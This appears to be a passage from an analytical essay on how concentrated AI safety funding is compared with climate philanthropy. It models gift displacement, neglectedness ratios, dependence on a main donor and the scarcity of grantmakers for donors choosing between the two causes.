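A committee that averaged its members' scores would give everything to the research group, even though no member strongly favors it. Letting each evaluator direct half the money funds both evaluators' favorites. The curves also prevent duplication, because an evaluator who sees that others have already paid for a project will value the next dollar to it less and fund something else. However, one evaluator who is wrongly enthusiastic about a harmful project can get it funded unless the donor steps in.

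In 2025, only the Freedom panel strongly favoured the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The institute probably would not have received a large grant that year if it had needed support from a majority of the panels.

Tallinn still sets the direction. His published priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, laws that make developers liable for harm, committees with veto power, and off-switches. He also wants to fund constructive uses of AI, such as health technology and tools that help people think. Evaluators who share none of these aims may receive little money to direct, so the process produces a range of views centred on one donor's interests.

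### Who pays for campaigns to slow AI

If new donors bring new strategies, campaigns that the largest AI safety donor doesn't favour should depend on other donors. Campaigns to slow or stop AI development are a good test, because they aim to restrict the companies that many AI safety groups work with. Some people in the field complain that Coefficient and those close to it prefer cooperating with AI companies and national security officials over mobilising a worried public. These complaints are mostly anecdotal, so the grants are better evidence.

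The grants fit the prediction, but there are few of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's recommended grant in 2025 came from a round in which Tallinn was the only donor. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, has had a large fortune of its own since Buterin gave it cryptocurrency in 2021. Two of the best-known organisations calling for a slowdown have thus had major support from donors other than Good Ventures.

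In 2026, Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. If both paid for every grant in proportion to their gifts, nearly half of any money for a slowdown campaign in that round came from Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Good Ventures. Such a campaign would not depend on Coefficient's advice, but it would still depend partly on Moskovitz's money. A grantee could lose that money if he withdrew from the round, even if Coefficient's views stayed the same.

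Good Ventures' money might be missing from these campaigns for other reasons. Coefficient may think they are unlikely to succeed, or it may leave them to Tallinn because he already funds them. In the second case, Tallinn's giving has displaced some of Good Ventures', and the field has gained less variety than it appears to from a list of grants. The campaigns are also hard to separate from the work on policy safeguards that Coefficient funds, because a rule that requires companies to pass safety tests before releasing a model could also slow them down.

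Even if the fund's entire $63 million round in 2026 had gone to campaigns for a slowdown, that would be only about 3 per cent of expected AI safety giving for the year. AI safety has a second strategy, but it would need far more money to match the first.

### Whether the donors caused the variety

Climate funding became more varied as its donors multiplied, but two other changes could also explain the variety. The failure of cap-and-trade would have pushed even a single sensible donor towards cities, courts and grassroots groups. Funding also grew quickly. A donor who has paid for the best projects in one area will look elsewhere as the budget rises, so more money should lead to more strategies even if the number of donors stays the same.

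New staff can also change a funder's strategy even when its donors stay the same. Kramer said that Jonathan Pershing, a former US climate negotiator who joined Hewlett in 2017, and other new arrivals asked what it would take to reach net zero emissions instead of how to cut emissions the most by 2030. In response, ClimateWorks and its existing supporters rethought their whole strategy. ClimateWorks then began working on removing carbon dioxide from the air, one of the areas critics had accused climate funders of ignoring.

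The strongest evidence that independent donors matter comes from approaches that had little money until a new donor funded them, such as Founders Pledge's work with the political right. Even there, another funder might have stepped in a year or two later, particularly after the 2024 election. The Earth Fund's first gifts are evidence on the other side, because this much larger new donor initially planned to give most of its money to organisations that older foundations already supported.

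Evidence from AI safety can't settle the question either, because the field is young, one donor has dominated it for most of its history, and nobody can observe what ten equal donors would have funded. Comparing the two fields can't isolate the effect of donor numbers, because the fields also differ in age, size and subject. A more convincing test would follow many small areas within each field, record when each new donor arrived, and check whether money for unusual approaches then rose by more than expected from the donor's overall giving.

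### Variety without more donors

A donor who wants more strategies can give money to regrantors and let them choose. The Earth Fund's $43 million allowed the Hive Fund for Climate and Gender Justice to support small local groups that a billionaire's staff would be unlikely to meet. The Hive Fund had made a three-year, $300,000 grant in 2020 to Link Houston, a community transport group that had attracted little interest from big climate funders. The FTX Future Fund's regrantors also found AI projects that the fund said it would otherwise have missed. Regranting adds strategies only if the regrantors are free to choose them. Donors earmark much of what they give to ClimateWorks, which has no endowment, so its staff can't easily pursue a strategy that its backers dislike.

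Separate internal teams are easier to set up, but to produce different strategies they need different beliefs as well as different territories. ClimateWorks divided its work into a grid of 30 squares but applied the same theory of how governments make policy to all of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels disagree much more, because each has its own view of what matters. Founders Pledge instead has one team spread its grants across regions and political outcomes so that a single election can't ruin all of them. This protects better against bad luck than against mistakes in the team's reasoning.

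Open calls let in applicants whom a funder doesn't know, but the funder usually chooses in advance which problem they will work on. In 2021 ClimateWorks invited climate justice groups to propose projects for removing carbon dioxide from the air, partly to reach beyond its usual grantees. Many of the groups opposed carbon removal itself, fearing it would prolong fossil fuel production and bring new industrial plants to their neighbourhoods. ClimateWorks met some of the critics, and Basav Sen of the Climate Justice Project said they "kept going round in circles". Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund have more freedom to propose their own approach, but they compete for a small share of AI safety funding.

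## What concentration does to neglectedness

In 2023 foundations gave about 60 times as much to climate mitigation as the main AI safety donors gave to their field. By 2026 the ratio may have fallen to about three. For donors who treat low spending as a sign of opportunity, AI safety would then be much less neglected than it was. But more than half of the field's 2026 money comes through Coefficient Giving. A new gift can therefore do more or less good than donors would expect from total spending alone, depending on how Coefficient reacts to it and which groups can take Coefficient's money.

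### How far the ratio has fallen

The table's climate total for 2023 comes from Esmaeili and colleagues. Its climate totals for 2025 and 2026 are based on the assumption that foundations gave $6 billion each year, as they did in 2024. The AI safety total for 2023 is the sum of about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The AI safety totals for 2025 and 2026 come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

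| Year | Climate foundations ($ million) | AI safety ($ million) | Ratio | AI safety without Coefficient ($ million) | Ratio without Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,800 | 80 | 60 | 34 | 141 |
| 2024 | 6,000 | 245 | 24 | 77 | 78 |
| 2025 | 6,000 | 566 | 11 | 157 | 38 |
| 2026, expected | 6,000 | 1,852 | 3.2 | 852 | 7.0 |

The size of the fall is uncertain because both the 2023 and 2026 ratios are uncertain. Open Philanthropy's 2023 figure uses a narrower definition than Coefficient's later ones, which include security and building up the field. If the wider definition would have doubled the 2023 figure, that year's ratio was about 38. For 2026, counting only half of Coefficient's commitments as payments raises the ratio to 4.4. If climate giving has also grown by 30 per cent a year since 2024, the ratio is 7.5.

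Coefficient Giving's own estimate that climate received about 20 times as much as AI safety is hard to interpret. It compares $9–15 billion for climate in 2023, including gifts from individuals, with AI safety funding in 2024. A ratio of 20 implies that AI safety received $450–750 million in 2024, about two to three times the $245 million in the table. Dividing the same climate range by $245 million gives a ratio of 37 to 61.

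If the good done by an extra dollar is proportional to 1/S, where S is total spending on a cause, the ratio is also a break-even point. Suppose a donor thinks that, at equal funding, an extra dollar would do R times as much good on climate as on AI safety. The donor should choose climate if R is greater than the ratio. A donor who put R at 10 would have chosen AI safety in 2025, when the ratio was 11, and climate in 2026. If returns diminish more slowly, in proportion to 1/√S, the break-even point fell only from 7.7 in 2023 to 1.8 in 2026.

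### When a new gift displaces an old one

Suppose a new donor gives $1 million to an AI safety group, and Good Ventures responds by giving the group $500,000 less. Half of the gift has displaced Good Ventures' money, which is now free for something else. If r is the fraction displaced, V is the value of a dollar to the group and W is the value of a dollar in Good Ventures' next use for it, each dollar of the gift is worth

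(1 − r)V + rW

With r = 0.5, V = 10 and W = 8, the value is 5 + 4 = 9. The donor loses only a tenth of the expected benefit, even though half the money in effect goes elsewhere.

The loss depends on what Good Ventures does with the $500,000 and on what the new donor cares about. The field still gains the full $1 million if Good Ventures gives the money to another AI safety group, but only $500,000 if it buys malaria nets. In that case, a donor who cared only about AI safety would set W to 0 and value the gift at 5.

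GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, faced this problem early because Good Ventures was much larger than its other donors. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Each does better by hiding their plans and waiting for the other to pay. GiveWell preferred that they be honest and each pay half.

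In a real case from 2014, a donor told GiveWell privately about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had adjusted fully for the gift, SCI would have raised $6.3 million and the donor would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. They settled on $6.8 million, so r was 0.5. One reader proposed weighting the two positions by the money behind each, but then the gift would have increased SCI's total by only about $220,000, and the rule would nearly always favor a dominant donor.

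The following year, GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies for Good Ventures. The table applies the same values of V and W to all three.

| Policy | What Good Ventures does | r | Value of another donor's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Funging" | Waits, then fills whatever gap remains | 1 | 8 |
| "Splitting" | Commits in advance to a fixed share | 0 | 10 |
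| "Matching" | Gives $1 for each $1 from others | −1 | 12 |

Funging fills every gap but gives other donors a reason to stay away, while matching attracts them but lets their choices determine where Good Ventures' money goes. GiveWell chose splitting, which required no negotiation with individual donors and gave them no reason to hold back. It recommended that Good Ventures cover all of the most valuable gaps, worth $24.9 million, and about half of a wider set, for a total of $44.4 million. S. Nageeb Ali, an economist whom Open Philanthropy (2016) consulted, hadn't come across splitting before but thought it defensible.

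Splitting works less well when a charity's unmet needs last for years. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging when gaps carry* (2016) explains why. If a small donor gives $1 million this year, next year's gap is $1 million smaller, so a large donor who pays half of each gap gives $500,000 less. The year after, it gives $250,000 less, and so on until it has withdrawn the full $1 million. If only a fraction k of each year's remaining gap carries over, the eventual displacement is

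r = k/(2 − k)

When half the gap carries over (k = 0.5), a third of the gift is eventually displaced. A group that wants to hire five researchers will probably still want them next year, so k is high. A chance to influence a bill disappears after the vote, so k is close to 0. A new donor who wants to avoid displacement should therefore look for urgent, one-off needs.

The 50 per cent share was also controversial. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* argues that Good Ventures' fair share was probably more than 80 per cent, because it was so much richer than GiveWell's other donors. But a larger share displaces more over time. If half the gap carries over, r rises from 0.33 at a 50 per cent share to 0.44 at 80 per cent.

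GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped splitting in 2016 in favour of a budget that didn't depend on the size of the charities' gaps. Coefficient Giving is more flexible in its AI safety spending. It says it aims to keep expanding as long as it finds opportunities worth backing, so a new donor who funds one of them could reduce what Coefficient spends. Nobody has measured r for AI safety, though, and Coefficient has so many other proposals that it may soon spend the money on another one.

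A large funder's grant can also displace individual donations. In *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project to the Centre for Effective* (2017), the Centre for Effective Altruism expected a $2.5 million grant to leave it only $1.5 million better off that year, because some of its larger individual donors would give less. That is an r of 0.4. Open Philanthropy (2017) was less worried than usual, since it thought those donors had similar values and would presumably use their money well elsewhere. Still, a grant like this makes a charity more dependent on its main funder, both because the funder gives more and because other donors give less.

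In climate philanthropy no single donor is big enough to offset most new gifts, but many donors may each give slightly less in response. If 20 foundations each cut $25,000 after a $1 million gift, they displace half of it. Pooled funds with a public target make such displacement more likely. Forests, People, Climate, a joint effort to halt tropical deforestation, has raised more than $1.2 billion towards a goal of $2 billion, according to the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*. A $10 million gift now adds its full value if the fund would otherwise fall short, but only saves later donors $10 million if the fund is certain to reach its goal and then stop fundraising.

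Climate funders have had a similar argument about adaptation, or preparing for the effects of climate change. Helen Mountford, who runs ClimateWorks, recalls that many feared it would draw money away from cutting emissions. She now thinks adaptation can bring in donors from development, health and farming who would not have funded emissions cuts, in which case it displaces little. Total giving for emissions cuts has kept growing, which fits her view but doesn't prove it, since giving might have grown faster without competition from adaptation.

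None of this evidence points to a large difference in r between the two causes. If half of an AI safety gift is displaced to uses four-fifths as good, and nothing is displaced in climate, the 2026 break-even point falls from 3.2 to 2.9, so only donors who were nearly indifferent between the causes would switch. Displacement matters more for choosing grants than for choosing causes, because r can be close to 1 for a group that Good Ventures was about to fund and close to 0 for one it will never fund.

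### Money that doesn't come from the main donor

A group can be short of money even when Coefficient admires its work and has plenty to give. In an online discussion in May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's grantmaking on AI governance, gave several reasons, including that some groups were trying to diversify their funders and money from other funders was scarcer than Coefficient's.

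Funders sometimes state how much of a budget they will supply. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, it aimed to provide "about half" of the institute's annual budget (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). Tallinn offered the first Lightcone Commons round $10 million on condition that other funders matched it. Many of Coefficient's top grantees set their own ceilings.

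Such limits could restrict funding across the whole field. If every AI safety group in 2026 refused to take more than half its budget from Coefficient, Coefficient could place at most $852 million, the amount that everyone else expects to give. It would be unable to place about $148 million of its planned $1 billion. If the limit were 40 per cent, it could place at most $568 million. The true shortfall would be larger, because some of the other donors' money goes to groups that Coefficient doesn't fund.

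Many groups evidently accept much more than half of their funding from one donor. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists two general grants from October 2026, one of $22.7 million from Coefficient and one of $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. To take equal amounts from both, Epoch AI would have had to turn down 98 per cent of Coefficient's money.

At a 50 per cent ceiling, each independent dollar lets a group accept another dollar from Coefficient, so r is −1, as it is under matching. With V = 10 and W = 8, the independent dollar is worth 12. It would be worth 15 if Coefficient's next use for its money were worth only 5, perhaps because the money would otherwise wait for a suitable grant.

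Two published estimates put the advantage of independent money higher. Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that the grants it could recommend to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024), Todd, who had served as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, guessed that groups that could not get Good Ventures money had access to only about a quarter of the available funding. He estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in the fund's latest round.

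Both are judgements by people inside the field, and Coefficient was trying to recruit donors. Todd at least had some direct evidence. The fund had planned to give $5–15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million. It also published a list of groups that would have received more if it had another $5 million or $10 million to give. Todd warned that the list wasn't very reliable, because the evaluators had thought less about those extra sums.

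The advantage has probably shrunk since then. Good Ventures reopened some of the areas it had closed, and funding from outside Coefficient is on course to grow elevenfold between 2024 and 2026, compared with sixfold for Coefficient. But some of the new money isn't independent enough for every group. Removing the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million and the $34 million or so that Moskovitz gives outside Coefficient leaves $568 million. A policy group that wants to avoid both funders can therefore draw on less than a third of the headline total.

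New funding can also fail to arrive. Todd mentioned The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, as a promising new donor. It once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* says the money seems not to have materialised. A more recent donor, the German investor Jan Beckers, committed €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026. That €7–17 million a year is small next to Coefficient's budget but useful to European policy groups that don't want to look as if Americans are paying for their views.

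The number of donors can also overstate how much independent money is available. Open Philanthropy said that more than 20 other philanthropists were interested in its recommendations, but each gave far less than it did and typically wanted to fund only a narrow subset of the grants. A group outside all those subsets would get no money from these donors, however many there were.

A new donor has much less of an advantage in climate than in AI safety. A climate group that refused money from the Bezos Earth Fund in 2025 would still have had access to about 97 per cent of foundation giving. Grantees seeking a second funder have many to choose from, except in small areas that depend on one foundation.

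The value of independent funding is therefore one reason to prefer AI safety to climate, but only for donors who will make their own funding decisions. A donor who asks Coefficient to make the same grants it would make with Good Ventures' money gets little of this benefit, unless the grantee cares who the funder is.

### The chance of losing the main donor

A field's total says nothing about how long the money will last. Suppose the total is T, and there is a probability p that the field loses an amount L. If an extra dollar does good in proportion to 1/total, its expected value compared with its value at the headline total is

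1 − p + p × T/(T − L)

Suppose AI safety funders fall a little short of their forecasts and give $1.645 billion in 2026, and the field has a 10 per cent chance of losing Coefficient's $1 billion. The loss would leave $645 million, making an extra dollar 2.55 times as valuable. The expected value of an extra dollar is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.55 = 1.155, or about 15 per cent above the headline figure.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases, keeping the 10 per cent chance. That probability is only an illustration, and a large climate donor might be more or less likely to leave than Coefficient.

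| Field and possible loss | Total ($ billion) | Loss ($ billion) | Increase in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety loses Coefficient, lower total | 1.645 | 1.0 | 15% |
| AI safety loses Coefficient, full forecast | 1.852 | 1.0 | 12% |
| AI safety loses Moskovitz and Tuna only | 1.852 | 0.83 | 8% |
| Climate loses the Bezos Earth Fund | 6.0 | 0.18 | 0.3% |
| Climate loses MacKenzie Scott | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

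The last row assumes that all of the $1 billion Scott gave to environmental groups in 2025 was for mitigation. Even then, losing her would affect climate far less than losing Coefficient would affect AI safety.

A 12 per cent increase moves the 2026 break-even point from 3.2 to 3.6, a small change compared with the fall from 11 to 3.2 in a single year. Raising the expected value by 35 per cent would require a 30 per cent chance of losing Coefficient.

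The calculation also leaves out the chance that a similarly rich donor arrives, which should be counted along with the risk that Coefficient leaves. Suppose AI safety has a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion and a 30 per cent chance of gaining $3 billion from new fortunes such as those of Anthropic's founders. An extra dollar is then worth about 7 per cent less than the headline figure.

If a group spends a gift this year and Coefficient leaves next year, the gift has already had its effect at today's lower marginal value. Only money still available after Coefficient leaves can have the higher value. A donor can hold some money back for such an emergency, when each dollar might do twice as much good, or help groups build reserves. Fragility is therefore a stronger argument for changing when and how a donor gives to AI safety than for moving money there from climate.

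### Whether money or grantmakers are scarce

When Coefficient was hiring AI grantmakers in spring 2026, it told applicants that each hire would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It said that if it hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year. On this view, AI safety has plenty of money but too few people to spend it well, so another donor's money would also have to wait.

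Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes evaluates applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, couldn't see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient begged for grantmakers and organisations he thought worth funding still lacked money. He said he could immediately name five that could absorb another $10 million in ways that were positive even by Coefficient's standards. His examples, which he hadn't thought through in detail, were Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund hires evaluators who may have much less experience than Coefficient wants. They investigate for a month or two and move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

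Muehlhauser replied that a good group could have a funding gap for several reasons besides wanting other donors. It might be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. It might have expanded its plans soon after its last grant, when Coefficient had no time to investigate again, or it might be waiting in Coefficient's queue. He also said that Alexander might be relying on old information about groups that had just received large grants. Another participant pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the previous year.

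Muehlhauser also distinguished between answering applications and finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet. As far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund did little besides answer applications. Finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar, and he expected his team's new hires to spend most of their time on that and on planning strategy.

This resolves much of Alexander's dilemma. Part-time evaluators can be good at giving more money to familiar groups but unable to create a new auditing body. Still, he is partly right, because a group stuck in a queue could use another donor's money at once. His evaluators can be useful without matching Coefficient's staff, as long as they choose well enough that acting now is better than waiting.

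If delay reduces the value of AI safety grants by roughly 20 per cent a year, a donor with $10 million who waits a year for expert advice gets the equivalent of $8 million of grants now. A donor who spends $500,000 on an independent evaluator can give $9.5 million immediately, and does better if the evaluator's grants are at least 84 per cent as good as the expert's. On the same assumption, a new hire at Coefficient who moves $30 million one year earlier adds about $6 million of value, which is a lot for one employee but much less than $30 million.

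Events later in 2026 support both men's views. In September, Coefficient Giving still called staff time the main limit on its impact. But it was making decisions faster than before, and by mid-October its careers page listed no open jobs. It may have filled its posts, or it may have lacked the managers to supervise additional junior staff, a limit Muehlhauser had mentioned in May.

At the other end of the field, a small programme called grantmaking.ai clearly ran out of money before it ran out of endorsed projects. It received 581 applications for a $1 million round, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33 at about $30,000 each. If all 33 came from the endorsed group, about $1.8 million more would have paid for the other 58, which the reviewers had already evaluated, at the same average size.

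The opposite happened in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. The fund had forecast $14–28 million, but its donors funded $63 million of recommendations, or about $5 million for each of the twelve part-time evaluators. Low-cost evaluation can become difficult when the sums grow and the grants are controversial. The chief executive of the company that runs the round wrote of confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and the fund didn't carry out some of their recommendations.

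Good projects may be scarcer than money or evaluators. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that its staff had looked for opportunities they were missing and found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready to start. Muehlhauser has said the same about right-of-centre AI policy, where he thought millions of dollars were available but few proposals met his team's standard. Others in the field replied that Coefficient didn't know the right people. If they are right, good projects seemed scarce partly because grantmakers lacked the connections to find them.

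A new donor can infer different things from low funding depending on the type of scarcity. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, 20 of them good, the first funder examined them all, and only 10 per cent of those it left unfunded were good. If it had time to examine only half, 14 of the 90 it left unfunded would be good, or 16 per cent. Among the 50 it never examined, 20 per cent would be good. A new donor should therefore ask Coefficient which proposals it rejected and which it never examined.

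The main funder faces a similar problem with its own choices. Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, compares it to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Being a programme's only donor is likewise some evidence of having overrated it, and driving other donors away removes a check on the funder's judgement. This is another reason for Good Ventures to leave part of a budget unfilled, unless it is very confident. The comparison is loose, though, because other donors may never have heard of the programme.

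In climate, evaluators are scarce mainly in countries that foundations don't know well. Menon and Dooley add that foundations worry about how much money groups there can absorb, and often have to rediscover what already works. A donor who paid for local grantmakers might therefore also help other foundations use their money better. Climate has many advisory groups, though, so a new donor in the United States or Europe probably won't have to wait for one overworked team.

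### Choosing between causes and choosing grants

A donor's position relative to Coefficient can matter more than total funding. The table starts with the 2026 funding ratio and applies several of these effects to the AI safety gift. In each row, climate is the better choice for a donor who thinks it would be more promising than AI safety at equal funding by more than the factor shown.

| The AI safety gift | Break-even point |
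|---|---|
| Funding totals only | 3.2 |
| Half displaced to uses 80 per cent as good | 2.9 |
| Also a 10 per cent chance that Coefficient leaves | 3.3 |
| Also a year's wait for a grantmaker, at a cost of 20 per cent | 2.6 |
| No wait, and a group that can't take Good Ventures' money, where a dollar does twice as much good | 6.5 |

The last row includes the displacement discount as a precaution, though such a gift would probably displace little. A donor who thought climate five times as promising as AI safety would choose climate in the first four rows and AI safety in the last.

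That comparison is unfair to climate, however, because it sets a carefully chosen AI safety grant against an average climate grant. A donor who can find an AI safety group twice as good as the average may be able to find a climate group that is too, which would bring the break-even point back to 3.3. Climate's total also combines areas with very different levels of funding. Between 2019 and 2023, foundations gave an average of $60 million a year for transport in the United States and about $100,000 a year for transport in Indonesia, according to Esmaeili and colleagues. That is a ratio of about 600 to 1, far larger than the ratio of the two countries' transport emissions, although America's are many times Indonesia's.

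Under the 1/S model, an extra dollar would do 30 times as much good in Indonesia as in the United States, even if there were 20 times as much to achieve in the United States. This exaggerates the opportunity, since Indonesia may receive little money partly because it has few groups to fund. But the gap between the two countries is still far larger than the threefold gap between climate and AI safety, so a climate donor could do more good by moving money to Indonesia than by changing causes.

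Concentration is most likely to change the choice of cause for donors who have independent money, can evaluate grants themselves and think the two causes are almost equally promising after accounting for each one's total funding. A donor who thinks climate would be 100 times as promising as AI safety at equal funding, or a tenth as promising, would make the same choice in every row of the table. Concentration would affect only which groups that donor supports and when they give.
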